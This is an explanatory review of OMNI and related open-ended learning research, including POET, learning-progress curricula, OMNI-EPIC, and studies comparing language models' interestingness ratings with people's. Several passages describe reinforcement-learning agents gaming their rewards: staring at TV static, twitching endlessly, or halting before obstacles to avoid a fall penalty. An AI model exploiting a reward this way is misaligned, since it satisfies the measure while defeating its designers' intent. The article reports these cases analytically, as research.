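# OMNI: using foundation models' sense of what is interesting to drive open-ended learning

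## Before 2023: AI-generating algorithms and the search for a measure of interest

OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) is a method for deciding what an artificial agent should learn next. Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced it in the 2023 paper *OMNI* and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The method selects only tasks that a statistic shows the agent is currently getting better at and that a language model judges worth learning. The larger aim is an open-ended system, one that keeps producing new and worthwhile tasks or behaviours without a fixed final goal.

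The agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions in an environment, usually a simulated one, receive a numerical reward when they do well, and adjust so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A foundation model, such as GPT-4, is a large model trained on broad data, mostly made by people. A language model is a foundation model that works on text. A curriculum is the rule for choosing which tasks an agent trains on, and how often, as training goes on.

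*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) gives a small example of why curricula matter. In the video game Minecraft, an agent had to reach a target through four rooms separated by lava and walls. An agent that practised only this task made no progress. Another agent followed a five-step curriculum, starting with a single room and then two rooms with lava between them, and learned the final task to an acceptable level. A person can write five steps by hand, but not a curriculum for thousands of tasks, let alone an unlimited number.

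### Algorithms that generate AI

OMNI is part of a research programme that Clune (2019) set out in *AI-GAs*. Clune describes most researchers as following a manual path, in which they look for the pieces that intelligence might need, one paper at a time, and assume that somebody will eventually fit dozens or hundreds of them together. He proposed an AI-generating algorithm, which would itself learn how to produce general AI. The precedent is computer vision, where researchers first wrote whole systems by hand, then wrote only the features and let a program learn to use them, and from about 2012 let the program learn everything, with better results.

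An AI-generating algorithm would rest on three pillars. The first is learning the architecture, or wiring, of the neural network. By 2019, automated search had already produced some architectures better than those designed by people. The second is learning the learning algorithm, in which an outer training process shapes a network until it can learn new tasks quickly by itself. The third, to which OMNI belongs, is generating the training environments, along with their rewards and the order in which the agent encounters them. Clune considered this pillar the least studied and probably the hardest.

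Clune's main reason for thinking the plan possible is that it has worked once. Darwinian evolution, a simple and unintelligent procedure, started from the simplest replicators and arrived at the human mind. As an existence proof this is sound, but it establishes possibility and not much more. Evolution consumed, in Clune's words, "unfathomable amounts of computation", and nobody knows which of its ingredients did the work. Clune turns the gap into the research question: can a computer reproduce the parts that mattered without being the size of a planet? (Clune's bets on the speed of this route, and warnings about its dangers, are a separate dispute.)

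### The case against objectives

Clune doubted that rewarding an environment generator for environments that make agents more intelligent could work, even if someone could define and measure intelligence. For most of the search the score would carry no information, just as an IQ test would not help someone breeding bacteria decide which ones to keep. Worse, the score might be deceptive, rising steadily along a path that leads to a poor result.

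Deception is an old theme of two of OMNI's authors. Picture a robot in a maze that earns reward for getting close to the exit. If a dead end happens to run near the exit, the robot goes in and stays there, because every way out lowers its score. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, responded by throwing the objective away. Their algorithm, novelty search, keeps an archive of earlier behaviours and favours whatever behaves least like them. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper that builds on the method, gives the usual score, which is the average distance from a behaviour x to its k nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ:

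ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

In a maze, novelty search gives a low score to a robot that ends up in the same dead end as earlier robots and a high score to one that reaches an unvisited corner, regardless of where the exit is. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) reported that novelty search outperformed goal-directed search in a deceptive maze and in a walking task for a two-legged robot, although it ignored the goal in both.

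They drew a general lesson from such results and applied it well beyond computing in a 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. The steps that lead to a great discovery seldom resemble it, so a search that keeps only what looks like progress discards the stepping stones it will need. Microwave ovens, for example, came out of work on radar, and rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have produced them.

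The argument is strongest for distant goals. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, a chapter by the same pair, argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative its gradient. An ordinary objective may work well when the agent is already close to the desired skill, as Clune acknowledges. Searching for novelty alone also has a weakness, because once a robot has found a strange way to walk, nothing pushes it to walk well. Lehman, Stanley, Clune and others therefore developed "quality diversity" algorithms, which keep many kinds of solution and improve each within its kind. One such algorithm might return the fastest tall robot and the fastest short one, and let a design that evolved in one category take over another.

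### POET

These methods still searched inside a single environment that a person had made. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues, including Clune and Stanley (2019), let the environments change as well. They tested it in a two-dimensional world where a simulated two-legged walker crosses an obstacle course.

POET starts with level ground and an untrained network that controls the walker. It then repeats three operations. It trains each agent on its own course. Every so often, it copies a course whose agent scores at least 200 and changes the copy slightly, like making a gap wider or a stump taller. It also tests agents on one another's courses and replaces a course's agent whenever another does better. A new course joins the population only if an existing agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, where 230 counts as solving a course. Below that range the course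 is too hard to learn from for now, and above it there is little left to learn. POET gives priority to the most novel courses among those that qualify.

Exchanging agents between courses was important to POET's success. In one run, an agent on level ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. Its copy, on a course with small stumps, kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET later moved the upright walker back to the level course, where with further training it scored 349, compared with 309 for the croucher given the same amount of computation. When Wang and colleagues switched the exchanges off, POET solved none of the courses in their hardest class.

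They also trained fresh agents directly on three of the difficult courses POET had invented. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents had learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop, which avoids the 100-point penalty for falling. A more conventional curriculum raised the difficulty step by step towards the chosen course, using the same amount of computation. It often solved the easiest class of targets but not the two harder classes. The comparison favours POET, because the targets were all courses POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when an algorithm has no target of its own, researchers have little choice but to pick the tests afterwards.

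POET is also limited by its environment. Five parameters describe every course: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and ground roughness. Each has a maximum, so POET can reach the highest difficulty available. However long it runs, it cannot create other kinds of challenge, such as a door or a game of chess. The follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), described the original as a foundation that still struggled to balance creativity against optimisation.

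What was missing, in Clune's terms, was a Darwin Complete environment generator, one that can produce any possible learning environment. The term is an analogy to a Turing complete computer, which can carry out any computation. Clune's first candidate was a neural network that generates the data or world used to train a second network. An early version produced images that no person would recognise as handwritten digits, yet a network trained on them learned to read real digits four times faster than one trained on real examples. In later lecture slides, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Clune added ordinary computer code as a second candidate.

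Most of the environments such a generator could make would be impossible, trivial or nonsensical, so the hard part is choosing among them. In 2019, Clune tentatively proposed to reward environments in which agents trained elsewhere learn faster than untrained agents, and in which there is still something to learn. Clune also listed how to restrict the generator to environments "we find interesting" as a major open question.

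### Why novelty scores go wrong

Novelty search already has a measure of newness, but it depends on a distance function that a person has to choose. In a maze the choice is easy, because the designer can compare where the robots end up. Comparing the weights of their networks would be a mistake because, as Clune points out, nearly infinitely many different settings make a robot fall over immediately. Lehman and Stanley's insight was to compare behaviours in a space where differences are interesting, which means the designer has already decided what counts as interesting.

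In a richer world this tends to fail. Clune's slides give two well-known examples. An agent rewarded for seeing new states can sit in front of a television showing static, because every frame is new, and one rewarded for new movements can twitch forever. Both agents earn their reward exactly as it was defined. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman and colleagues, compares such episodes, which are common in evolutionary computing, to stories of a genie who grants wishes literally.

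Zhang and colleagues treat the pattern as a case of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A novelty score may track interest reasonably well until an algorithm optimises for it. The algorithm then finds trivial variations that score as new, which far outnumber real discoveries. No one has proved that every formula must fail, but enough have failed to explain why they stopped looking for a better one.

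### Measuring what an agent can learn

Another line of research set interest aside and focused on which tasks an agent can learn now. POET selected tasks on which the agent's score fell within a fixed band. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) showed how this kind of selection can fail. In Minecraft, jungle planks exist only in jungles. If an agent starts in a jungle one time in five, its success rate at obtaining them cannot rise above 20%, however good it gets. A curriculum that favors tasks with middling success rates would keep assigning this one after the agent had mastered it.

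Kanitscheider and colleagues instead use learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. Success rates from a limited number of attempts are noisy, so the difference between two of them would mostly reflect chance. They therefore smooth the rate. After each evaluation, a "recent" estimate moves a small fraction of the way towards the new result. A second, "gradual" estimate follows the recent one in the same way, so it lags further behind.

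Suppose the fraction is a tenth, and an agent that always failed at a task begins to succeed half the time. After ten evaluations, the recent estimate is about 0.33 and the gradual one is 0.15. After fifty, they are 0.50 and 0.48. The two estimates diverge while the agent's performance is changing and converge again when it levels off, whether at 100% or at 20%, as with the jungle planks.

Before taking the difference, the method passes both estimates through a function that stretches the low end of the scale:

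f(p) = (1 − c)p / (p + c(1 − 2p)), with c = 0.1

learning progress = |f(recent) − f(gradual)|

(OMNI's appendix misplaces a bracket in the second line; the paper's pseudocode is correct.) The function leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and raises 0.1 to 0.5. If a task's recent estimate is 0.10 and its gradual one is 0.05, the function converts them to 0.50 and 0.32, so learning progress is about 0.18. For a task at 0.90 and 0.85, the same five-point gain becomes 0.988 against 0.981, a difference of about 0.007, which is some 25 times smaller. This stretching is meant to make the agent learn many tasks passably before perfecting a few. It also compensates for the delay that smoothing introduces, since success rates are lowest when an agent is just starting to learn a task.

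Taking the absolute value of the difference makes a fall in performance count as much as a rise. If only improvement counted, the agent would get better at a surface task such as finding saplings, spend more time above ground, and forget how to mine. Counting declines too brings forgotten tasks back into training as soon as performance on them drops. The curriculum then converts the scores into sampling probabilities that concentrate on the tasks with the most progress, but cap the advantage of any one task.

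Kanitscheider and colleagues tried this on 107 Minecraft items that an agent had to obtain on request. With the full system, the agent learned 82 of them, counting an item as learned at a success rate above 5%. An agent that drew its tasks uniformly at random learned 17. Much of the difference came from a bonus for collecting any item the agent could not yet reliably obtain. With that bonus, the random curriculum reached about 70 items, so learning progress added roughly a dozen. Kanitscheider and colleagues report little variation between runs, but they plot only one for each condition, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. Their results are good evidence that learning progress follows the frontier of an agent's abilities, but the size of the benefit is less certain.

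OMNI adopts this curriculum with small changes. The curriculum doesn't measure which tasks matter, because nothing in its formula refers to what a task is. Clune gives the example of reciting pi to more and more decimal places. Each extension is new, and an agent can learn it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a household agent that learns to lay out silverware in one arrangement, then in a slightly different one. Its success rate climbs each time, so learning progress is high and the agent can keep rearranging silverware indefinitely.

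## 2023: how OMNI picks tasks and what its experiments found

OMNI deals with the silverware problem by adding a filter to the learning-progress curriculum. A language model marks the tasks that a person would probably find pointless, given what the agent can already do, and the agent then rarely practises them. Zhang and colleagues reason that because people constantly write about what they find interesting or dull, a model trained on that writing should have learned their standards, so nobody has to turn them into a formula.

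### From success rates to a choice of task

During training, OMNI periodically measures how often the agent succeeds at each task on its list. It corrects these rates for luck by comparing them with the rates of an agent that acts at random. If random actions complete a task 20% of the time, a 20% success rate counts as no skill. OMNI then computes learning progress from the corrected rates and turns it into sampling weights, much as Kanitscheider and colleagues did.

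The language model comes in next. It serves as the "model of interestingness", and OMNI uses it to sort the tasks in a loop:

1. Take the unsorted task with the highest success rate and label it interesting.
2. Ask the model which of the remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can already do this one, and set those aside.
3. Repeat until every task has a label.

Finally, OMNI multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and leaves the other weights alone.

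This example uses three tasks from Crafter, one of the games in the experiments, and invented numbers. Suppose the agent succeeds at "collect wood" 90% of the time, at "collect 2 wood" 60% of the time and at "place table" 10% of the time. Learning progress gives them weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the agent would spend half its attempts on "collect 2 wood". The loop starts with the most successful task, "collect wood", and labels it interesting. The model then marks "collect 2 wood" as boring but leaves "place table" unsorted. "Place table" is now the most successful unsorted task, so it is labeled interesting too, and every task has been sorted. The weight of "collect 2 wood" drops from 0.5 to 0.0005, and the other two stay the same. After the weights are rescaled to add up to one, the agent spends about 60% of its attempts on "place table", 40% on "collect wood" and 0.1% on "collect 2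 wood".

The language model still labels "collect wood" as interesting even though the agent has nearly mastered it. This does little harm, because the agent's learning progress on the task will soon fade. The agent also makes no learning progress on interesting tasks that are far too hard for it, so the language model never has to judge difficulty.

OMNI automatically labels the task the agent does best as interesting, without querying the model, even if that task is spinning in circles. Every other task counts as interesting unless the model labels it uninteresting. In practice, the label therefore depends more on whether a task is redundant than on whether it is worth doing, although Zhang and colleagues mean it to cover both.

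The prompt describes the environment, the objects in it and how tasks are phrased. It states the agent's goal, which is to "learn as many interestingly different skills as possible", then lists which tasks the agent does well and which ones the model should judge. It also includes a few example judgements, a technique known as few-shot prompting. For Crafter the model was GPT-3, and Zhang and colleagues published its stored answers along with their code.

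### Crafter and BabyAI

Crafter is a two-dimensional game like Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. Its tasks build on one another, since a pickaxe requires a table and a table requires wood. Zhang and colleagues removed enemies and hunger from the game and used the 15 of its 22 tasks unrelated to survival as the interesting tasks. They added 90 boring tasks, which are the interesting ones with a number attached, such as "collect 2 wood" or "collect 10 wood". They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent fails by definition, to represent the many things far too hard for a beginner.

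BabyAI is a grid world of small rooms containing keys, balls, boxes and doors. The agent receives four kinds of instructions in simple English: go to an object, pick one up, open a door, or put one object next to another. Each task is a sequence of one to five instructions, so there are 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 tasks. Three quarters of them contain five instructions.

In both worlds, Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with uniform sampling, which picks every task equally often, and with learning progress alone. The table also includes their third experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, where the list of tasks grows during training. The counts are medians over ten runs.

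| | Crafter | BabyAI | AI2-THOR kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available tasks | 15 interesting, 90 boring, 1,023 unreachable | 1,364 | Unlimited |
| Length of each run | 100 million steps | 100 million steps | 1 million steps |
| Success rate that counts as learned | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Learned with uniform sampling | 4 (3 of them interesting) | 1 | 0 |
| Learned with learning progress alone | 55 (9 interesting) | 4 | 2 |
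| Learned with OMNI | 82 (14 interesting) | 8 | 13 |

The differences are much larger than the variation between runs. In Crafter, the 95% confidence interval is 80 to 87 tasks for OMNI and 54 to 56 for learning progress alone. Uniform sampling was bound to do poorly there because it spent about nine in ten attempts on impossible tasks. The gap between OMNI and learning progress is more informative, but its size depends on how Zhang and colleagues set up the game. They included six boring tasks for every interesting one. With a lower ratio, learning progress would have selected boring tasks less often.

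OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks, which its design did not guarantee. Subtracting the interesting tasks from the totals leaves roughly 68 repeats learned with OMNI and 46 with learning progress alone, even though OMNI had almost eliminated practice on them. Average success over all 105 reachable tasks was 56% with OMNI and 42% without the language model. Presumably, an agent that has learned to mine coal can collect five pieces by continuing to mine, while an agent that has spent its time practising collecting different amounts of wood may never learn to mine coal. This is the best evidence in the paper that the filter improves learning in general, rather than just moving effort towards the tasks its authors preferred.

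The BabyAI result is much weaker. Average success was 0.47% with uniform sampling, 0.59% with learning progress and 0.75% with OMNI. OMNI's average is about what an agent would score by doing ten of the 1,364 tasks perfectly and failing the rest, compared with a little over six for uniform sampling. The ranking of the three methods is statistically solid, but with success rates this low, it is hard to learn much about open-ended progress.

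### Whose idea of boring?

Zhang and colleagues tested the language model's judgments by replacing it with an "oracle", a hand-made rule that labels tasks according to the researchers' own definition of boring. In Crafter, OMNI did almost as well with GPT-3 as with the oracle. So GPT-3 could apply the definition reliably, and better labels would have helped the agent little.

But the definition came from the researchers, who decided that repeats were boring and taught the model that rule through worked examples in the prompt. No human judges took part. The near tie with the oracle shows that a language model can follow a stated taste and that following it helps the agent. It doesn't show whether the model's own taste resembles that of people in general, which other researchers studied later.

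A harder version of Crafter added compound tasks, which combine simpler ones. The agent learned 67 tasks with learning progress alone, 96 with OMNI and 101 with the oracle, so using the language model gave about 85% of the improvement that perfect labels gave.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the language model with sentence embeddings, which need less computation. An embedding represents a sentence as a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can then call a task boring if its embedding is too close to that of a task the agent already does well. This is roughly novelty search's distance function applied to task descriptions. The method matched OMNI on the repeated tasks but failed on compound tasks, probably because similarity in wording is a poor guide to whether a combination offers anything new.

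The embedding result suggests that the main Crafter experiment would have come out the same with a simple similarity score in place of the language model. "Collect 2 wood" is just "collect wood" with a number added, and recognizing that takes no sense of what people find interesting. The compound tasks, where the similarity score failed, are stronger evidence for using a language model.

Another test, with synonyms, exposed a mistake in the language model's judgments. Zhang and colleagues added tasks that use different words for the same thing, such as "gather" for "collect". The model marked "gather wood" as boring for any agent that could already collect wood, as most people would. But the agent reads its task as a bag of words, which records only which words occur, and it starts training without knowing what any of them mean, so it still had to learn "gather". The agent learned 307 tasks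 with the original prompt and 393 with a prompt that corrected the mistake.

The problem was easy to fix once they had noticed it, but it points to a weakness in borrowing human notions of interest. What people find trivial depends on what they already know, and a learning agent may know almost none of it. A task too dull for a person to mention can be exactly what the agent needs. Somebody has to notice such cases and describe the agent's limitations in the prompt, which brings back some of the hand design that OMNI was meant to avoid.

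### Reruns and rivals

Outside researchers have since repeated the Crafter experiment. *Syllabus* (Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library for curricula that includes its own version of OMNI. This version's success rates in Crafter matched those of the original code throughout training, so a bug or a lucky set of runs is unlikely to explain the original result.

In the same study, Sullivan and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that ignores learning progress and weights each task by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The weight is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Rules of this kind get stuck on Minecraft's jungle planks, but in Crafter this one clearly beat learning progress. Adding OMNI's language-model filter to the simpler rule brought no improvement.

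If every curriculum lacked a sense of what is interesting, the filter should have helped here too. In Crafter, it may mostly correct a weakness of learning progress, which reacts to every change in the success rate of every repeated task. Sullivan and colleagues don't explain the result, and they trained for 10 million steps, a tenth of the original length, so the filter might help later in training. Still, the result means that the jump from 55 tasks to 82 is specific to one way of measuring what an agent can learn.

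OMNI was hard to test more widely because tasks in the other three benchmarks used to compare curricula were numbered levels or maps, and a language model has no basis for rating level 137 as more or less interesting than level 138. OMNI only works where a short description captures how tasks differ.

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*. They argue that methods like OMNI judge whether each task is valuable in itself and ignore how practising one task affects the others. In Crafter, for instance, placing a table isn't much of an achievement, but the agent can't make a pickaxe without one. They instead ask a language model, before training starts, which tasks are likely to help with which others, and the curriculum then favours the tasks that help with others.

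Pappalardo and colleagues tried this on 256 goals in Craftax, a larger and harder relative of Crafter. When the aim was to reach a single goal, their method made substantial progress on targets where a curriculum based on learning progress made little or none. When the aim was to do well on all 256, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse skills it had already learned. So a language model's knowledge can help a curriculum in ways unrelated to interest, and OMNI's prompt makes little use of this knowledge.

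Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, wrote a curriculum for Craftax by hand instead of using a language model, relying on what they knew of the game's recipes and levels. Their agents scored 46.7 on average. Published scores for curricula written by language models are 45.9 with an 80-billion-parameter model and 48.6 with a 235-billion-parameter model. In a game whose rules people know completely, a careful expert can apparently provide most of what a language model would. A language model is more useful where nobody can write the list of tasks.

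### A kitchen without a task list

Zhang and colleagues' third experiment takes place in such a setting. They used a kitchen from AI2-THOR, a three-dimensional simulator of household rooms. The kitchen contains objects such as apples, mugs and a microwave. The agent sees the room through its own camera and has thirteen actions, including moving ahead, picking something up, opening, slicing and filling with liquid. The simulator selects the object each action should apply to. A task can be any sequence of conditions for the agent to bring about, so there are infinitely many possible tasks and OMNI can't sort them all.

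In this version GPT-4 invents the tasks, rather than removing uninteresting ones from a list it is given. The prompt lists what the agent can already do (tasks it completes more than 60% of the time) and what it can't do yet. GPT-4 then proposes tasks that should be learnable and interesting, this time without worked examples. These are added to a growing list, and how often the agent practises each task depends on its learning progress.

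An invented task is useless for reinforcement learning unless something can tell when the agent has completed it. GPT-4 therefore writes each task both in English and as code that checks the state of the kitchen. For "Pick up an apple, then put it down", the code checks that the simulator lists the apple as picked up and later no longer does. The agent earns a reward once it has met the conditions in order, minus a small penalty for each step it took. The same approach could work in any simulator that lets programs read the world's state, which makes it a bigger advance on the Crafter version than one would guess from the task counts.

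It also gives GPT-4 control over what counts as success. The agent learns whatever the code rewards, and the code may be less strict than the task description. In the apple example, the code accepts any final location for the apple. That hardly matters there, but a longer task gives the code more ways to differ from the description.

After a million steps, the median agent had learned 13 tasks with OMNI, 2 with learning progress alone and none with uniform sampling. These results don't show how much of OMNI's advantage came from choosing interesting tasks. The agents in the two comparison groups drew their tasks at random from the infinite space, and most of those tasks were far too hard. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for tasks that were learnable as well as interesting. GPT-4 may have helped largely by suggesting things that a beginner in a kitchen could manage, which would have beaten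 random tasks even if they were all dull. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed another group of agents, with GPT-4 asked only for tasks of suitable difficulty.

The scoring adds to the problem. Nobody can test an agent on infinitely many tasks, so Zhang and colleagues tested each method on the tasks it had sampled during training. The 13 tasks and the 2 tasks therefore come from different test sets, and a method that samples easier tasks scores higher. A separate set of kitchen tasks, written by people and hidden from all three methods, would have been a fairer test.

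Even with better scoring, the variety of tasks would still be limited. GPT-4 could keep combining apples, mugs and microwaves into new tasks forever, but every task had to fit the same floor plan and the same thirteen actions.

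## 2024 to 2026: environments written by models, and tests of their judgment against people's

In the kitchen experiment, GPT-4 invented tasks for an environment that other people had built. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), Faldor, Cully and colleagues, including Zhang and Clune from the original OMNI team, had a language model create the environments too. EPIC stands for "Environments Programmed in Code". For each new task, the model writes a program that sets up the world, its moving parts and the reward. The group presented the work at ICLR in 2025.

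### How OMNI-EPIC builds a task

The agent is R2D2, the small robot from *Star Wars*, in the PyBullet physics simulator. It can drive forwards or backwards, turn left or right, jump, or do nothing. It senses the state of its joints and sees through a low-resolution camera.

OMNI-EPIC keeps a growing archive of tasks that robots have solved or failed, each with an English description and its code. The researchers seed the archive with three descriptions. In one run, robots learned both a seed task, crossing a bridge with gaps, and the first task the system generated, crossing a bridge with moving segments.

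The system picks an archived task at random, finds the tasks most similar to it, and shows them to a language model. The model then proposes a new task that should be both interesting and learnable. In this run, the model combined the two bridges into one with gaps and moving segments.

The language model then turns the description into Python code. For a bridge with moving segments, the code should place the robot at one end, move the segments at every time step, reward progress across the bridge, and end the attempt if the robot falls off. If the code doesn't compile, the error message goes back to the model, which revises the code up to five times.

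Before training starts, a model compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and rejects the task if it isn't interestingly different. This second check is needed because the task generator sees only a small part of the archive and can repeat an old task. Faldor and colleagues compare the check to a researcher searching the literature to see whether an idea drawn from a few papers is new.

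To train a robot on a new task, the system starts with a copy of the network that solved the most similar archived task. For example, the robot that learned to cross the combined bridge had previously learned to cross the moving segments.

The language model also writes a separate function that checks whether the robot succeeded. Separating this check from the reward makes sense because the reward has to guide learning along the way. For the task "run forward", the reward might increase with speed and a natural gait, while the success check only tests whether the robot has passed a certain point. Since the robot never trains on the success check, it has less opportunity to exploit it.

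If the robot fails, the model can simplify the world or change the reward, and the robot tries again. After a set number of failures, the system archives the task as failed, and it still influences later tasks. Later platform tasks left out pushing after a robot couldn't push a box to its target on a moving platform, and the system made an obstacle course with fewer obstacles after another robot couldn't get through the original.

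### What the runs showed

In the run with the bridges, robots solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected 1. It was one of five such runs, all short because training takes a lot of computation.

The count of 16 relies on success checks written by a language model. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge the same kind of outcome, and the people agreed with the checks 72.7% of the time. Mistakes in the checks can spread, because a task wrongly marked as solved becomes a starting point for later tasks.

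A related problem is that a task's code can differ from its description, as the published code for "Construction Site Cleanup" does. The task comes from a longer run of 200 iterations in which the researchers trained no robots and assumed that every task could be solved. Its description tells the robot to pick up 15 pieces of debris and place them in the correct bins while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator. But the robot has no arms, and the code counts touching a piece of debris as picking it up. The bins are solid blocks, so pushing a brick against the side of the right one counts as putting it in. The coded task may still be a good one for a robot to learn.

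The longer run produced a lot of variety. None of the seed tasks had moving objects, yet the system generated moving platforms, levers, a soccer match and a search-and-rescue mission in a two-storey building.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Faldor and colleagues built one version without the archive and another without the interest judgments. They measured diversity by converting each task's description and code into an embedding, plotting the embeddings on a two-dimensional grid and counting the occupied squares. The full system filled more squares than either reduced version. But they ran each version only three times, so even if every full run beat every run of a reduced version, chance alone would produce this one time in twenty.

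Faldor and colleagues also introduced a measure of progress, ANNECS-OMNI. *Enhanced POET* had counted the environments that a system creates and eventually solves, leaving out those that are too easy or too hard when they first appear. ANNECS-OMNI also requires that a foundation model judge the task interesting compared with earlier ones. Over five runs of each version, the full system scored higher than both alternatives, and its count was still rising when the runs ended. They call this "a new high watermark" for open-ended algorithms.

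The comparison with the version that lacks interest judgments is partly circular, because a model's judgments of interest both filter the other version's tasks and determine which version did better. The count could keep rising while people lost interest in the tasks. The diversity measure avoids this problem because it uses no judgment of interest, although an embedding can represent a trivial difference as a large one.

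OMNI-EPIC also falls short of Darwin Completeness because it can only create tasks that PyBullet can simulate. Faldor and colleagues propose letting the model install other simulators or write its own. They trained a separate specialist for almost every task and didn't test whether any robot could handle tasks it had never practised. The results support the claim that a model can keep supplying varied tasks that robots can learn, but they don't show whether learning those tasks would give a robot general ability.

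### Curricula without a judge of interest

Several curriculum papers from 2026 build on these ideas but don't use a model to judge what is interesting. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, keep the archive and the model-written environments, and add the fixed goal of making a single agent good at Craftax. Their model, Qwen3-235B, writes modified versions of the game. An early version might give the agent workstations and materials for making iron armour, and a later one might take them away. They choose which versions to build on using p(1 − p), the simple rule that beat learning progress in Sullivan and colleagues' Crafter tests.

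The agent averaged 48.55 points in the ordinary game, 17% more than the best competing method in the experiments. It made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15%. When the language model wrote environments without information about the agent's performance, the average fell to 41.12, about the same as with no curriculum. These results are good evidence for generating environments in code, and achieving them did not require judging which environments were interesting.

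*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) applies the same p(1 − p) rule to maths word problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, rewrites the problems and learns from them. The archive sorts problems into categories that the researchers chose, such as professional or recreational settings, and keeps the most learnable problem in each. With the full set of rewriting methods, the model's accuracy rose from 88.0% to 94.1% on problems like those in training, and from 77.4% to 83.7% on a harder set. On MATH-500, a broader test, it rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, which is within the margin of error.

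DéjàQ also shows that a learnability score can favor flawed problems. More than a third of the problems the trained models wrote were invalid, and higher-scoring problems were more likely to be invalid. A middling success rate can mean that a question is ambiguous rather than at the right level of difficulty. Röpke and colleagues suspect that as the model improved, it struggled to write new problems that were both valid and hard enough, so flawed ones took up more of the archive.

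Pappalardo and colleagues keep OMNI's measure of learning progress, but their curriculum favours tasks that should help with other tasks. One goal in Craftax was to hold 64 pieces of wood. Their agents ended with an average success rate of 17%, while agents trained using learning progress alone never succeeded. The successful agents first spent much of their training on holding smaller amounts of wood. OMNI's prompt for Crafter taught the model to label tasks like these as boring, so filtering tasks by interest could have removed the steps the agents needed.

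The agents in these papers all trained toward skills chosen in advance, which made it easier to do without a model that judges what is interesting. An open-ended system has no such target, so if it uses OMNI's approach, its success depends heavily on whether models have learned people's sense of what is interesting.

### Comparing models' ratings with people's

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, tested this with 18 maths problems, mostly taken or adapted from American school competitions. They asked 63 people with some college maths to rate ten problems each for interest and difficulty, on scales from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same problems 20 times each. The models included GPT-5, o3, DeepSeek R1 and several from Qwen, Llama and Mistral.

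The models' average ratings matched people's well. R², the share of the variation in people's averages that a model's averages account for, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. When Mishra and colleagues split the participants into two halves and compared their averages, they got 0.72, so the better models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The small set of problems probably made agreement easier. For example, it included "What is 28 + 13?", which hardly anyone would find interesting.

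But most models failed to reproduce the range of people's opinions. Mishra and colleagues measured roughly how many points the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one group's spread into another's. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. GPT-5 was 21.2 points from the humans and o3 was 21.9. The closest model was Mistral 7B, a small and much weaker model, at 12.4. Pooling o3 with three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.1. A curriculum that relies on one model may therefore follow a single average taste and miss problems that some people love and others find dull.

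The models' ratings of interest also tended to follow their ratings of difficulty more closely than people's did. The R² between the two ratings averaged 0.47 for individual people and was 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OMNI already uses learning progress to handle difficulty, so if its model of interestingness mostly measures difficulty too, this second filter adds much less than it seems to.

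OMNI-EPIC asks models to judge tasks that models have written, and the evidence that such judgments match people's is weaker still. Mishra and colleagues had o3, Mistral 7B and a Qwen reasoning model write 90 competition problems, removed the invalid ones by hand and showed the rest to 30 new participants. People rated them around 60 out of 100 on average, so models can write problems that people enjoy. But the highest correlation between any model's ratings and people's was 0.34, which could be chance, compared with roughly 0.7 to 0.9 on the original problems. The correlations may have dropped partly because the new problems were more alike, since none was as dull as 28 + 13.

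Abdullahu and Grabner (2025), in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, ran a similar comparison between people and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, using photographs. When asked whether a single photograph was interesting, both people and GPT-4o nearly always said yes. Asking which of two photographs was more interesting gave more informative answers. GPT-4o agreed with the majority 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On pairs where at least four of five people agreed, it matched their choice 73.8% of the time.

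Those figures exclude the 36% of pairs for which GPT-4o chose whichever photograph came second, even after the researchers swapped them. A system that uses a model to choose between tasks would have to check for the same bias.

### Picbreeder without people

Rating a fixed set of items is a limited test, because in an open-ended system each choice affects what comes next. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) studies a whole sequence of choices by recreating Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures that ran from 2008 to about 2016. Users picked an image they liked from a small group, the site produced mutated copies, and they picked again. They could publish the result for other users to build on.

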